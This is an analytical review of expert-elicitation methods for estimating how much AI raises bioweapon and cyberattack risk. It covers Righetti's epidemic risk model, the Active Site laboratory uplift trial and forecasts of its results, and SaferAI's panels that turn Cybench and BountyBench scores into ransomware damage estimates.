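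Real panels disagree at least as much as this one. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of respondents put the baseline at or below 0.005 per cent, and a quarter put it at or above 1 per cent, which is 200 times as high. Even five times the lower figure, 0.025 per cent, is less than a tenth of the median respondent's baseline. Whether the estimated risk crosses an absolute threshold therefore depends far more on whom the organisers ask and how they combine the answers than on whether a model passes the test.

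The same arithmetic applies to the value of safeguards. A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A fivefold rise from 0.005 per cent adds at least 20, and one from 1 per cent adds at least 4,000. These are minimums because an epidemic could kill many more than 100,000 people.

A threshold stated as a ratio would avoid some of this disagreement. Two experts whose baseline estimates differ a hundredfold could still agree that a capability would multiply the risk by five. To find out whether they do, the organisers need to calculate each respondent's ratio and report how much the ratios vary. The institute's chart of the 2025 results shows a 95 per cent confidence interval around each median. The interval reflects how much the median might shift with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts disagree,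 so a large panel can have a narrow interval even when few of its members accept the median.

Experts disagreed about biological attacks long before language models. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used the Delphi method to collect experts' views while the US government was reviewing the risks of some biological research. They argued that weighing those risks required estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security, and called such assessments "fraught with uncertainty". A related Delphi study, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, asked which principles and safeguards should govern laboratory research for biological defence, a question experts can answer without agreeing on a probability.

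Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models but came to very different conclusions. Righetti also cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. That is about 13 per cent a year, though for a much broader category than epidemics that kill 100,000 people.

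If 2028 passes without a major human-caused epidemic, forecasts of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent will score almost equally well, so the outcome will reveal little about which was more accurate.

### An estimate built from parts

A single figure for the overall risk doesn't show why experts disagree. Righetti instead estimated the parts separately for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. In general terms, the model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti estimated these from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and forecasting data.

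The capability condition is met if, in a trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that if both happened and nobody added safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before and 0.15 to 13 per cent after.

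Six domain experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate in March and April 2025. Righetti looked for experts whose published views differed. One of the experts, Gary Ackerman, had co-written the 2015 Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its survey. Righetti paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work.

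The reviewers read a draft that explained Righetti's reasoning and then gave their own range for each quantity. An online version of the model showed them what their figures implied, but they could give a different final overall estimate. This option guards against people's tendency to underestimate the later steps in a long chain of probabilities, which often happens because they forget to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Afterwards, as in a Delphi study, Righetti circulated a summary of the answers and reasons and let everyone revise their answers. One reviewer found the method hard to follow: "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

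| | Annual chance of an epidemic: baseline | With the AI capabilities | Expected deaths a year: baseline | With the AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers (median) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The 6 domain experts (median) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to the original estimate. That is fair for the levels of risk, given how wide the ranges are, but a capability threshold depends on the increase. Righetti's expected deaths go up by 12,000 a year and the domain experts' by only 2,000. (Subtracting one median from another is a crude way to measure what a group thinks, for the reason that the invented panel illustrates.)

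The difference affects Righetti's main conclusion for policy. He values 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. That definition mentions thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the same value per death, the domain experts' increase comes to about $18 billion. Righetti's comparison with OpenAI's definition is also loose because the definition describes harm that actually occurs, while his figure is an average over many years, most of which would have no such epidemic.

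The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation, because they had seen his figures before giving their own. Righetti acknowledges this and presents it as a trade-off, since the larger survey's respondents answered independently but had less information. His baseline of 0.15 per cent is close to that survey's 0.3 per cent, which he says he didn't know when he made his estimate. He suggests his is lower partly because the survey also covered laboratory accidents. For the condition closest to his own, he puts the survey's figure at about 2 per cent. That is roughly seven times the survey's baseline, a rise similar to the one in his model.

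The reviewers still disagreed after seeing the same draft. On several quantities, one person's 90 per cent range lay entirely above another's, so the true value almost certainly fell outside at least one of their ranges. Righetti combined the ranges by taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. Like quantile averaging, this can produce a group range that hides such disagreement.

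Breaking the estimate into parts showed where the experts disagreed. When Righetti examined forecasts of whether an attempt would lead to an epidemic, both domain experts and superforecasters fell into two camps on an underlying technical question, and some had misunderstood the wording. He gave those forecasts little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. He left out some of the detail because it was sensitive, so readers can't fully check how he chose his estimate of that probability.

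The model also depends on a guess about motives. Righetti assumes that if AI made success more likely, the share of science graduates who would attempt an attack would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. Because the model multiplies its parts, this assumption alone doubles that group's contribution to the risk. A laboratory trial measuring how many more people could make a virus with AI wouldn't test this assumption about motives. One reviewer considered raising the figure but left it alone as "too speculative".

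## Biology forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the kind of trial that these surveys had asked experts to imagine. The 77 people in Parry and colleagues' survey also predicted its results before they were known, which gave a rare chance to compare expert judgement about uplift with a real outcome.

### What the trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials to use.

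The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2 per cent). With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

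With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. The interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

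The interval in percentage points still excludes the 10-point rise that Righetti, who co-wrote the trial, had assumed in his risk model. However, the trial's participants were mostly undergraduates, had only eight weeks and made a simpler virus than influenza.

The success rates on individual tasks, which were the preprint's secondary outcomes, look better for AI in the figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

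| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra task) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task widened to 80 per cent in the AI group against 62.5 per cent in the other, and the p-value fell to 0.025. But Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

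When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers added a statistical model that combined the five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, the results suggest that AI probably helped a little.

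The table also shows how easily an estimate built from steps can go wrong. In the internet-only group, 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, but multiplying the group's overall rates for each task gives about 1.2 per cent, which is roughly five times too low. An analyst would need conditional rates instead, because people who did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and nobody could start producing the virus before growing cells successfully.

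### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues' panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. This table compares the trial result with their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last two columns show the uplift that each pair of medians implies.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
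| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial's planners had also been too optimistic. They set the sample size by assuming that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues say the tasks proved much harder for novices than expert consultation and a pilot had suggested.

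Parry and colleagues also scored each forecaster on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule for quantile forecasts. Rules of this kind penalise each stated percentile according to its distance from the result and the side on which it misses. In the usual version, if q is the value that a forecaster gives for percentile α, and x is the result, the penalty is

α × (x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − α) × (q − x) if x is below q

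Suppose a forecaster's 90th percentile for a success rate is 20 per cent. If the result is 5 per cent, the penalty is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If the result is 35 per cent, which the forecaster had considered very unlikely, the penalty is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5.

The best-scoring fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

### How far to trust the ranking

The order of the groups is suggestive, but the differences between their forecasts were not statistically significant. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.179 for the internet-only forecast and 0.065 for the forecast with AI. Comparing the superforecasters with all the domain experts gave 0.727 and 0.239.

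Parry and colleagues call the order robust because it held in more than 75 per cent of the new samples they drew from their own respondents, but it may have differed in up to a quarter of them. The absence of virologists from the top fifth is stronger evidence. If accuracy were unrelated to group membership, this would happen by chance only about once in 65 tries. But anyone would notice this pattern only after seeing the results, and Parry and colleagues say that their choice of a fifth was arbitrary.

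The trial's results are also subject to chance. The preprint's method for calculating intervals, applied to the counts, gives a range of about 3 to 14 per cent for the true success rate without AI, and 2 to 13 per cent with it. The full panel's forecast of 12 per cent for the internet-only group is compatible with the data, but the virologists' 30 per cent is not. Every median for the AI group in the table was too high, including the superforecasters' 16 per cent.

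The ranking is even weaker evidence of who judges uplift best. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do, but their two medians imply the smallest relative gain from AI, close to the 1.42-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. All the ratios in the table fall within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot show which group's advice would have been best for a developer whose threshold depends on how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success.

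This is also only one trial, and low forecasts happened to be accurate in it. Superforecasters also gave low forecasts for AI benchmarks, which made them less accurate than the specialists. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results, even if superforecasters had no special insight into laboratories.

### How the result changed forecasts of an outbreak

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters returned and learned the result. When asked again about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

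This change is small after such a large surprise, but it may be reasonable, because the question included accidental laboratory leaks, and the trial provides little evidence about those or about attacks by trained scientists. The forecasters cut much more from their estimates of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish.

The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk also moved closer together. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement came from evidence rather than a wish to conform.

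The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial best gave a median risk estimate of 0.18 per cent at first and 0.10 per cent later. Giving them more weight would therefore have lowered the panel's first estimate somewhat. But a quarter of them started at 0.01 per cent or below and another quarter at 0.725 per cent or above, so forecasters who understood novices' abilities about equally well still disagreed greatly about the risk.

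### Why written tests gave a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95 per cent interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and just over 17 per cent with a language model, a ratio of about 3.4.

Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2 per cent.

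The written-test study and the laboratory trial both offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the contrast between their results. The tasks were different, however. A written test supplies a clear question, usually in an expert's words, and a novice can submit the model's answer. Doing so would often have worked well, because on most of the tests the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used one.

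In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and carry out the advice by hand for weeks. They also had good alternatives to AI. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile.

What the comparison group already has can matter in written work too. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave all the novices the key published paper. Those with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58, which is no real difference. (The researchers had accidentally left part of the instructions out, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

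Professional scientists may be having a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Which step is the obstacle?

The trial's results for individual tasks don't fit well with the explanation that AI helps with knowledge and that the real barrier is manual skill. Biologists call this skill "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that people gain through practice.

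The planners assumed that AI would raise success by 5 percentage points for growing cells and by 27 for assembling DNA. Success was actually 14 points higher with AI for growing cells and 3 points lower for assembling DNA. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which was the easiest core task even though it supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. It did not seem to help with assembling DNA, even though that task begins with choosing materials and a method, which a participant can do entirely at a computer.

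Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis recorded that 56 people had requested the correct materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the rest appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench.

In fact, many had requested several options, only some of which were correct. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The 31 who chose wrongly might not have done as well with the right plan, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem.

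The explanation affects what a panel would recommend testing. A panel that blames a lack of manual skill will want another long laboratory trial, and may assume that better models will make little difference. If the obstacle is choosing the right materials, a developer can test each new model on that choice at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that future trials could show greater uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as a protection.

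New tests can also target other obstacles, such as interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on this skill because older benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

The Active Site trial left out some possible obstacles. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Someone who thinks obtaining supplies is the hardest part of an attack would have little reason to change their mind, whatever the result.

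### Repeating the trial

Active Site has committed to repeating the trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described further uplift studies as future work. The returning forecasters predicted a median success rate with AI of 7 per cent for a repeat in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. Those forecasts are close to the 2025 result and could be too low if the models' bad advice was a major cause of failure.

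In an article published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a trial co-author proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author also notes that it covered only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work. Testing whether AI could help a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

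## Facilitated panels that turn cyber test scores into risk estimates

A laboratory trial like Active Site's is slow and expensive, and it tests only models that existed when it began. SaferAI has tried a cheaper approach for cyberattacks. Once a panel of specialists has linked benchmark scores to an attack's chance of success, anyone can use a new model's score to estimate the risk.

SaferAI has published two studies of this kind with human experts: a two-hour pilot about one step of an attack, and a much longer exercise about a whole attack.

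### The pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an online workshop about a criminal group attacking a large American company. The experts judged only one step of the attack, developing malicious software and getting it running. The researchers told them that a group without AI succeeds at this step 25 per cent of the time, an estimate professional forecasters had made for another study.

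The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

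Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered everything. The researchers dropped two of those seven because conversations after the workshop showed they had misread the question. That left five full sets of answers, plus answers to the first two tasks from the two people who had left early.

The published estimates were 30 to 35 per cent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. But the experts worked in two separate groups that reached very different conclusions. This table averages their final answers, which the paper lists individually.

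| Fastest human time for the task | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, the five remaining experts gave 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 per cent. The published range describes uncertainty about the panel's average, which falls in the gap between 38 and 70. A company that considered anything above 50 per cent unacceptable would learn more from the individual answers, because two were well below that limit and three were well above it.

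Group A thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that few people know how to use a model well, and that the puzzles are self-contained while real malicious software involves many connected problems. The groups disagreed about what the test measures, so more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve this. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, including trials that compare people with and without AI.

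The workshop may have created part of the split. There was no clear gap between the groups before they discussed any tasks. After one five-minute discussion, everyone in Group A gave a first answer of 35 per cent or more for the next task, and everyone in Group B gave 30 per cent or less. Chance alone would separate seven people this neatly about 6 per cent of the time. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network, though the group may simply have contained more sceptics. The groups met separately, so neither had to answer the other's best argument.

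The question was also too vague. Participants wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only occasionally. Some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Two of the five still lowered their estimates for the third task, but the order could have exaggerated the overall rise.

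### Choosing nine attacks to model

The main study, published in December 2025, aimed to estimate the annual damage from whole attacks, so the researchers first had to choose which attacks to model. Murray and colleagues sorted attackers into five levels of ability, from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. SaferAI started from 560 combinations, which matches the five levels multiplied by the 16 critical sectors on the US government's list and seven common types of attack.

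Some entries on the list of attack types, such as phishing, are only one stage of an attack, so the researchers worked with cybersecurity experts to write descriptions of complete attacks. They also merged the sectors into four groups, putting together those with similar weaknesses and appeal to attackers. Then they filtered the combinations for prevalence, realism and expected help from AI, and removed duplicates, which left nine.

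| Attacker | Attack | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud | Small or medium-sized company |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Organisation with sensitive records |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Small or medium-sized company |
| Criminal syndicate | Overloading an online service | Bank, retailer or telecoms company |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware | Small or medium-sized company |
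| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware | Large company |
| State-level group | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
| State-level group | Sabotage | Major electricity company |
| Top state agency | Espionage | Weapons manufacturer |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the victim's size, as do the two sabotage scenarios. SaferAI paired them to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger and better-defended targets.

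Favouring attacks that are already common makes the estimates easier, because there are past cases to work from, but it leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they think new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That period is now ending, so anyone who wants to keep using the nine scenarios would need to reassess whether new kinds of attack are still a small part of the risk.

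A regulator also cannot add up the nine results to get the total risk from AI-enabled cybercrime. The researchers found that experts could give credible estimates only for narrowly defined attacks, and covering most of the risk this way would take many more models.

### What the experts had to estimate

The human panel worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI used language models in place of experts for the other eight. The formula for each scenario has four factors:

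expected annual damage = A × F × P × D

A is the number of groups that carry out this kind of attack, F is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. SaferAI splits the total number of attempts into A and F because AI could attract new criminals or let existing ones attack more often, and the reasons for expecting each are different.

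If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

P is the product of the chances of success at each stage of the attack, assuming the group succeeded at the previous stage. For a group without AI, SaferAI estimated these chances at 60 per cent for getting in, 50 for running its own code, 70 for gaining an administrator's powers, 65 for spreading to other machines and 80 for locking the files. Multiplied together, these give about 11 per cent, before allowing for the remaining stages.

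The calculation still greatly simplifies real attacks. It treats each stage as a success or failure, though a real intruder might get in but leave traces that help the defenders later. Some stages can also happen several times in one attack, and the expert has to give one probability for all of them combined.

The formula also ignores connections between its factors. If attacks succeeded more often, they would be more profitable and more groups would probably attempt them, so the true risk would be higher than the formula implies. Companies losing more money would spend more on defence, which would lower the risk. Murray and colleagues kept defences fixed because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may hold for small companies, but it is less safe to assume in longer forecasts.

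The experts estimated ten parts of this model: six probabilities, the number of groups, the number of attempts, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Each expert did this for five benchmark tasks, making about 50 estimates. Every estimate had the four parts that the IDEA protocol requires, plus a written reason. After an online discussion led by superforecasters, the experts went through the estimates again.

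### Giving every expert the same weight

To combine the answers, the analysts turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions. A computer then picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability, drew a value for every part of the model from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to estimate annual damage. Repeating this many times produced an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' beliefs about total damage.

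Taking all the values from one expert at a time keeps each person's view intact. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and their chance of success, which would raise damage fourfold, and another thinks it will change neither. If the computer picked an expert at random for each value, half of its results would show a twofold rise, which neither expert expects, and the experts would seem to disagree less than they do.

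Even when a panel weights its members' estimates equally, one very high estimate can dominate the average. In SaferAI's panel, the distribution of total damage was so skewed that its mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. The median would better reflect what a typical panelist believed, but a regulator concerned with expected harm has good reason to want the mean.

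The way the analysts interpreted the ranges also matters. Hemming and colleagues had treated an expert's best guess as the median, but SaferAI treated it as the single most likely value. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of criminal groups, it used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert's lowest value is 100 groups, the most likely 200 and the highest 1,500, the mean is 400, twice the most likely value. The highest value therefore has a strong effect on the result, and it is probably the hardest for the expert to judge.

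Murray and colleagues think the method may miss catastrophes. They asked about average damage, and people find it hard to allow for a rare attack that costs hundreds of times more than usual. The researchers suggest modelling such attacks separately, and note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a certain amount.

### What the experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their quantity estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the spread of their probability estimates stayed about the same.

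Murray and colleagues point out that this could be partly an effect of the scale, since a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. A stage that succeeds 70 per cent of the time can improve by a factor of about 1.4 at most, while the number of criminal groups could in principle rise by a factor of ten. Whatever the cause, disagreement about quantities affects the result more than disagreement about probabilities, and cyber benchmarks provide the least information about quantities.

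The discussion shows why. On the number of groups, some experts argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business is the need for money and a reputation, not technical skill. One established operation demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from newcomers. Others thought new groups could work alone, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. On the number of attempts, the experts broadly accepted that AI could automate slow technical work, but some doubted that criminals would want to attack more often, since that would attract attention.

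Whether victims would pay was one of the most disputed questions, and many of the experts found it hard to judge from a coding benchmark. One argument was that coding and negotiation skills used to improve together in new models, but newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work and no better at writing. If so, the same benchmark score could imply different risks for models trained in different ways.

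Experts also disagreed about which criminals would benefit. AI might help weak groups a great deal and strong ones hardly at all. One expert argued that a few sellers of stolen access account for most of the market, and that ransomware groups are probably similar. If the strongest groups carry out most attacks, AI could raise the average group's chance of success without much changing the average attack's chance of success. A formula that multiplies one average by another can't show this difference.

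### Why agreement with the group is not accuracy

The researchers had no true answers to score the experts against, so they calculated each expert's "coherence to consensus". This is the rank correlation, across an expert's estimates, between the width of the expert's range and the distance from their best guess to the group's average. Experts score well if they give wide ranges when they are far from the group and narrow ones when they are close to it. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

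The idea is that people should become less sure when they learn that equally well-informed colleagues disagree. Murray and colleagues suggest that low scores may be a sign of overconfidence or underconfidence, but they say the score does not measure calibration, since the whole panel could be far from the truth.

There are other reasons not to treat a high score as a sign of accuracy. The argument for deferring to colleagues assumes that everyone has the same information, but organisers recruit a diverse panel because its members know different things. An expert who had investigated ransomware payments might be right to disagree confidently with the others about them, but would lose points for it. And because the correlation uses ranks, an expert whose ranges were all ten times too narrow could still get a perfect score, as long as wider ranges came with larger disagreements.

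The units could also distort the score. Ranges and distances from the average are numerically much larger for dollar figures than for percentages. If both go into the same correlation without adjustment, an expert would get a fairly high score just for answering both types of question. Weighting experts by this score would therefore be a mistake, and SaferAI did not do so.

### Who took part

SaferAI approached 43 people for the main study, all with an established record in cybersecurity or experience with similar studies. Nine agreed, about one in five. In the pilot, more than half of those invited accepted, but only five of the 20 ended up in the full results.

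The researchers describe their nine experts as a convenience sample, chosen for availability rather than representativeness. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. People who already worry about AI may be more eager to take part, while those who know most about real attacks may be too busy or not free to talk. Because the panel was small and one expert can dominate the average, the result could have changed noticeably if one different person had accepted the invitation.

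The pool of experts is also small. One of the pilot's co-authors sat on its panel, and three other named participants are co-authors of the main study. This overlap is understandable when few people know both AI and cybersecurity, but it means the main study is not an independent check on the pilot.

The amount of work probably discouraged people. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To reduce fatigue, they let the experts answer in their own time and skipped any stage that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. Some answers were still odd. One expert's figure for a group with AI was only a third of the supplied figure for a group without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one part of the model. These answers could be opinions, but they could also be mistakes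 made while filling in a very long form.

Neither study scored its experts on questions with known answers. In the main study, the experts received forecasting advice and did some simple calibration exercises, and the superforecasters challenged their reasoning. All of this may have helped, but the results don't show whether the experts' ranges were too narrow, as most experts' ranges were in the Delft studies. Without such scores, equal weighting was the sensible choice. Ten questions with known answers would have added only about a fifth to the first round's 50 estimates and given readers some idea of how far to trust the rest.

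### The effect of supplying a starting figure

Both studies gave the experts a figure for how often attackers succeed without AI. This lets the experts concentrate on what AI would change instead of arguing about the present. But people tend to stay close to a number they have been given, which psychologists call anchoring. In the pilot, two of Group B's three members gave final answers of 25.5 per cent for the easiest task, half a percentage point above the supplied figure. They may have thought the model was useless, or they may have had no firm view and stayed near the only number they had.

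SaferAI ran a small test of whether a specialist would notice bad starting figures. Murray and colleagues gave one specialist 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. They had warned the specialist that some might be false. The specialist objected to all three, and the researchers concluded that the process works, at least for cyber risks.

The researchers had raised one probability from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60. They had raised another from 70 to 90, which the reviewer also felt was a little high. Together, those two changes would have more than doubled the attack's overall chance of success. The reviewer reacted more firmly to the third, which the researchers had cut from 90 to 25. The test suggests that a forewarned specialist can tell when a figure is wrong, but may not see how wrong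 it is. A stronger test would compare estimates from experts who had already seen figures with estimates from experts who had not.

### What happens when models outgrow the tests

SaferAI considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or grading by another AI. It wanted tests that the best models were still far from completing, and Cybench met that condition at the time. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) reported results for eight models, most of which could not solve any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

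BountyBench is harder and more realistic than Cybench. It draws on 25 real software systems and on flaws that earned their finders between $10 and $30,485 (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The panel's risk estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. The experts may have found BountyBench more relevant to real attacks, or the five tasks chosen from it may only have covered a wider range of difficulty.

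To use the panel's answers, SaferAI had to identify the hardest task that a real model could reliably solve. The experts had assumed a model that could do every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, but real models can miss easier tasks and still solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of came from an OpenAI system, which found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of those and three much harder ones.

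The panel hadn't considered the 14th task, so SaferAI used a slightly easier one that the panel had. The paper ranks that task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, then by its own rule SaferAI should have used the task ranked 3rd, and the panel's estimate for the AI of late 2025 assumes too much ability. For Cybench, the error was to assume too little ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 tasks, and SaferAI took these to be the ones that the fastest humans solved in up to 45 minutes. The closest task that the panel had considered took humans only 11 minutes.

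Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that the company tried, at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results. AI World reports that Anthropic had already described the benchmark as no longer useful for tracking progress when it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics have observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

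Public results for BountyBench are less complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database lists ten AI agents and 24 tasks, but has results for only 28 per cent of the possible agent-task pairs.

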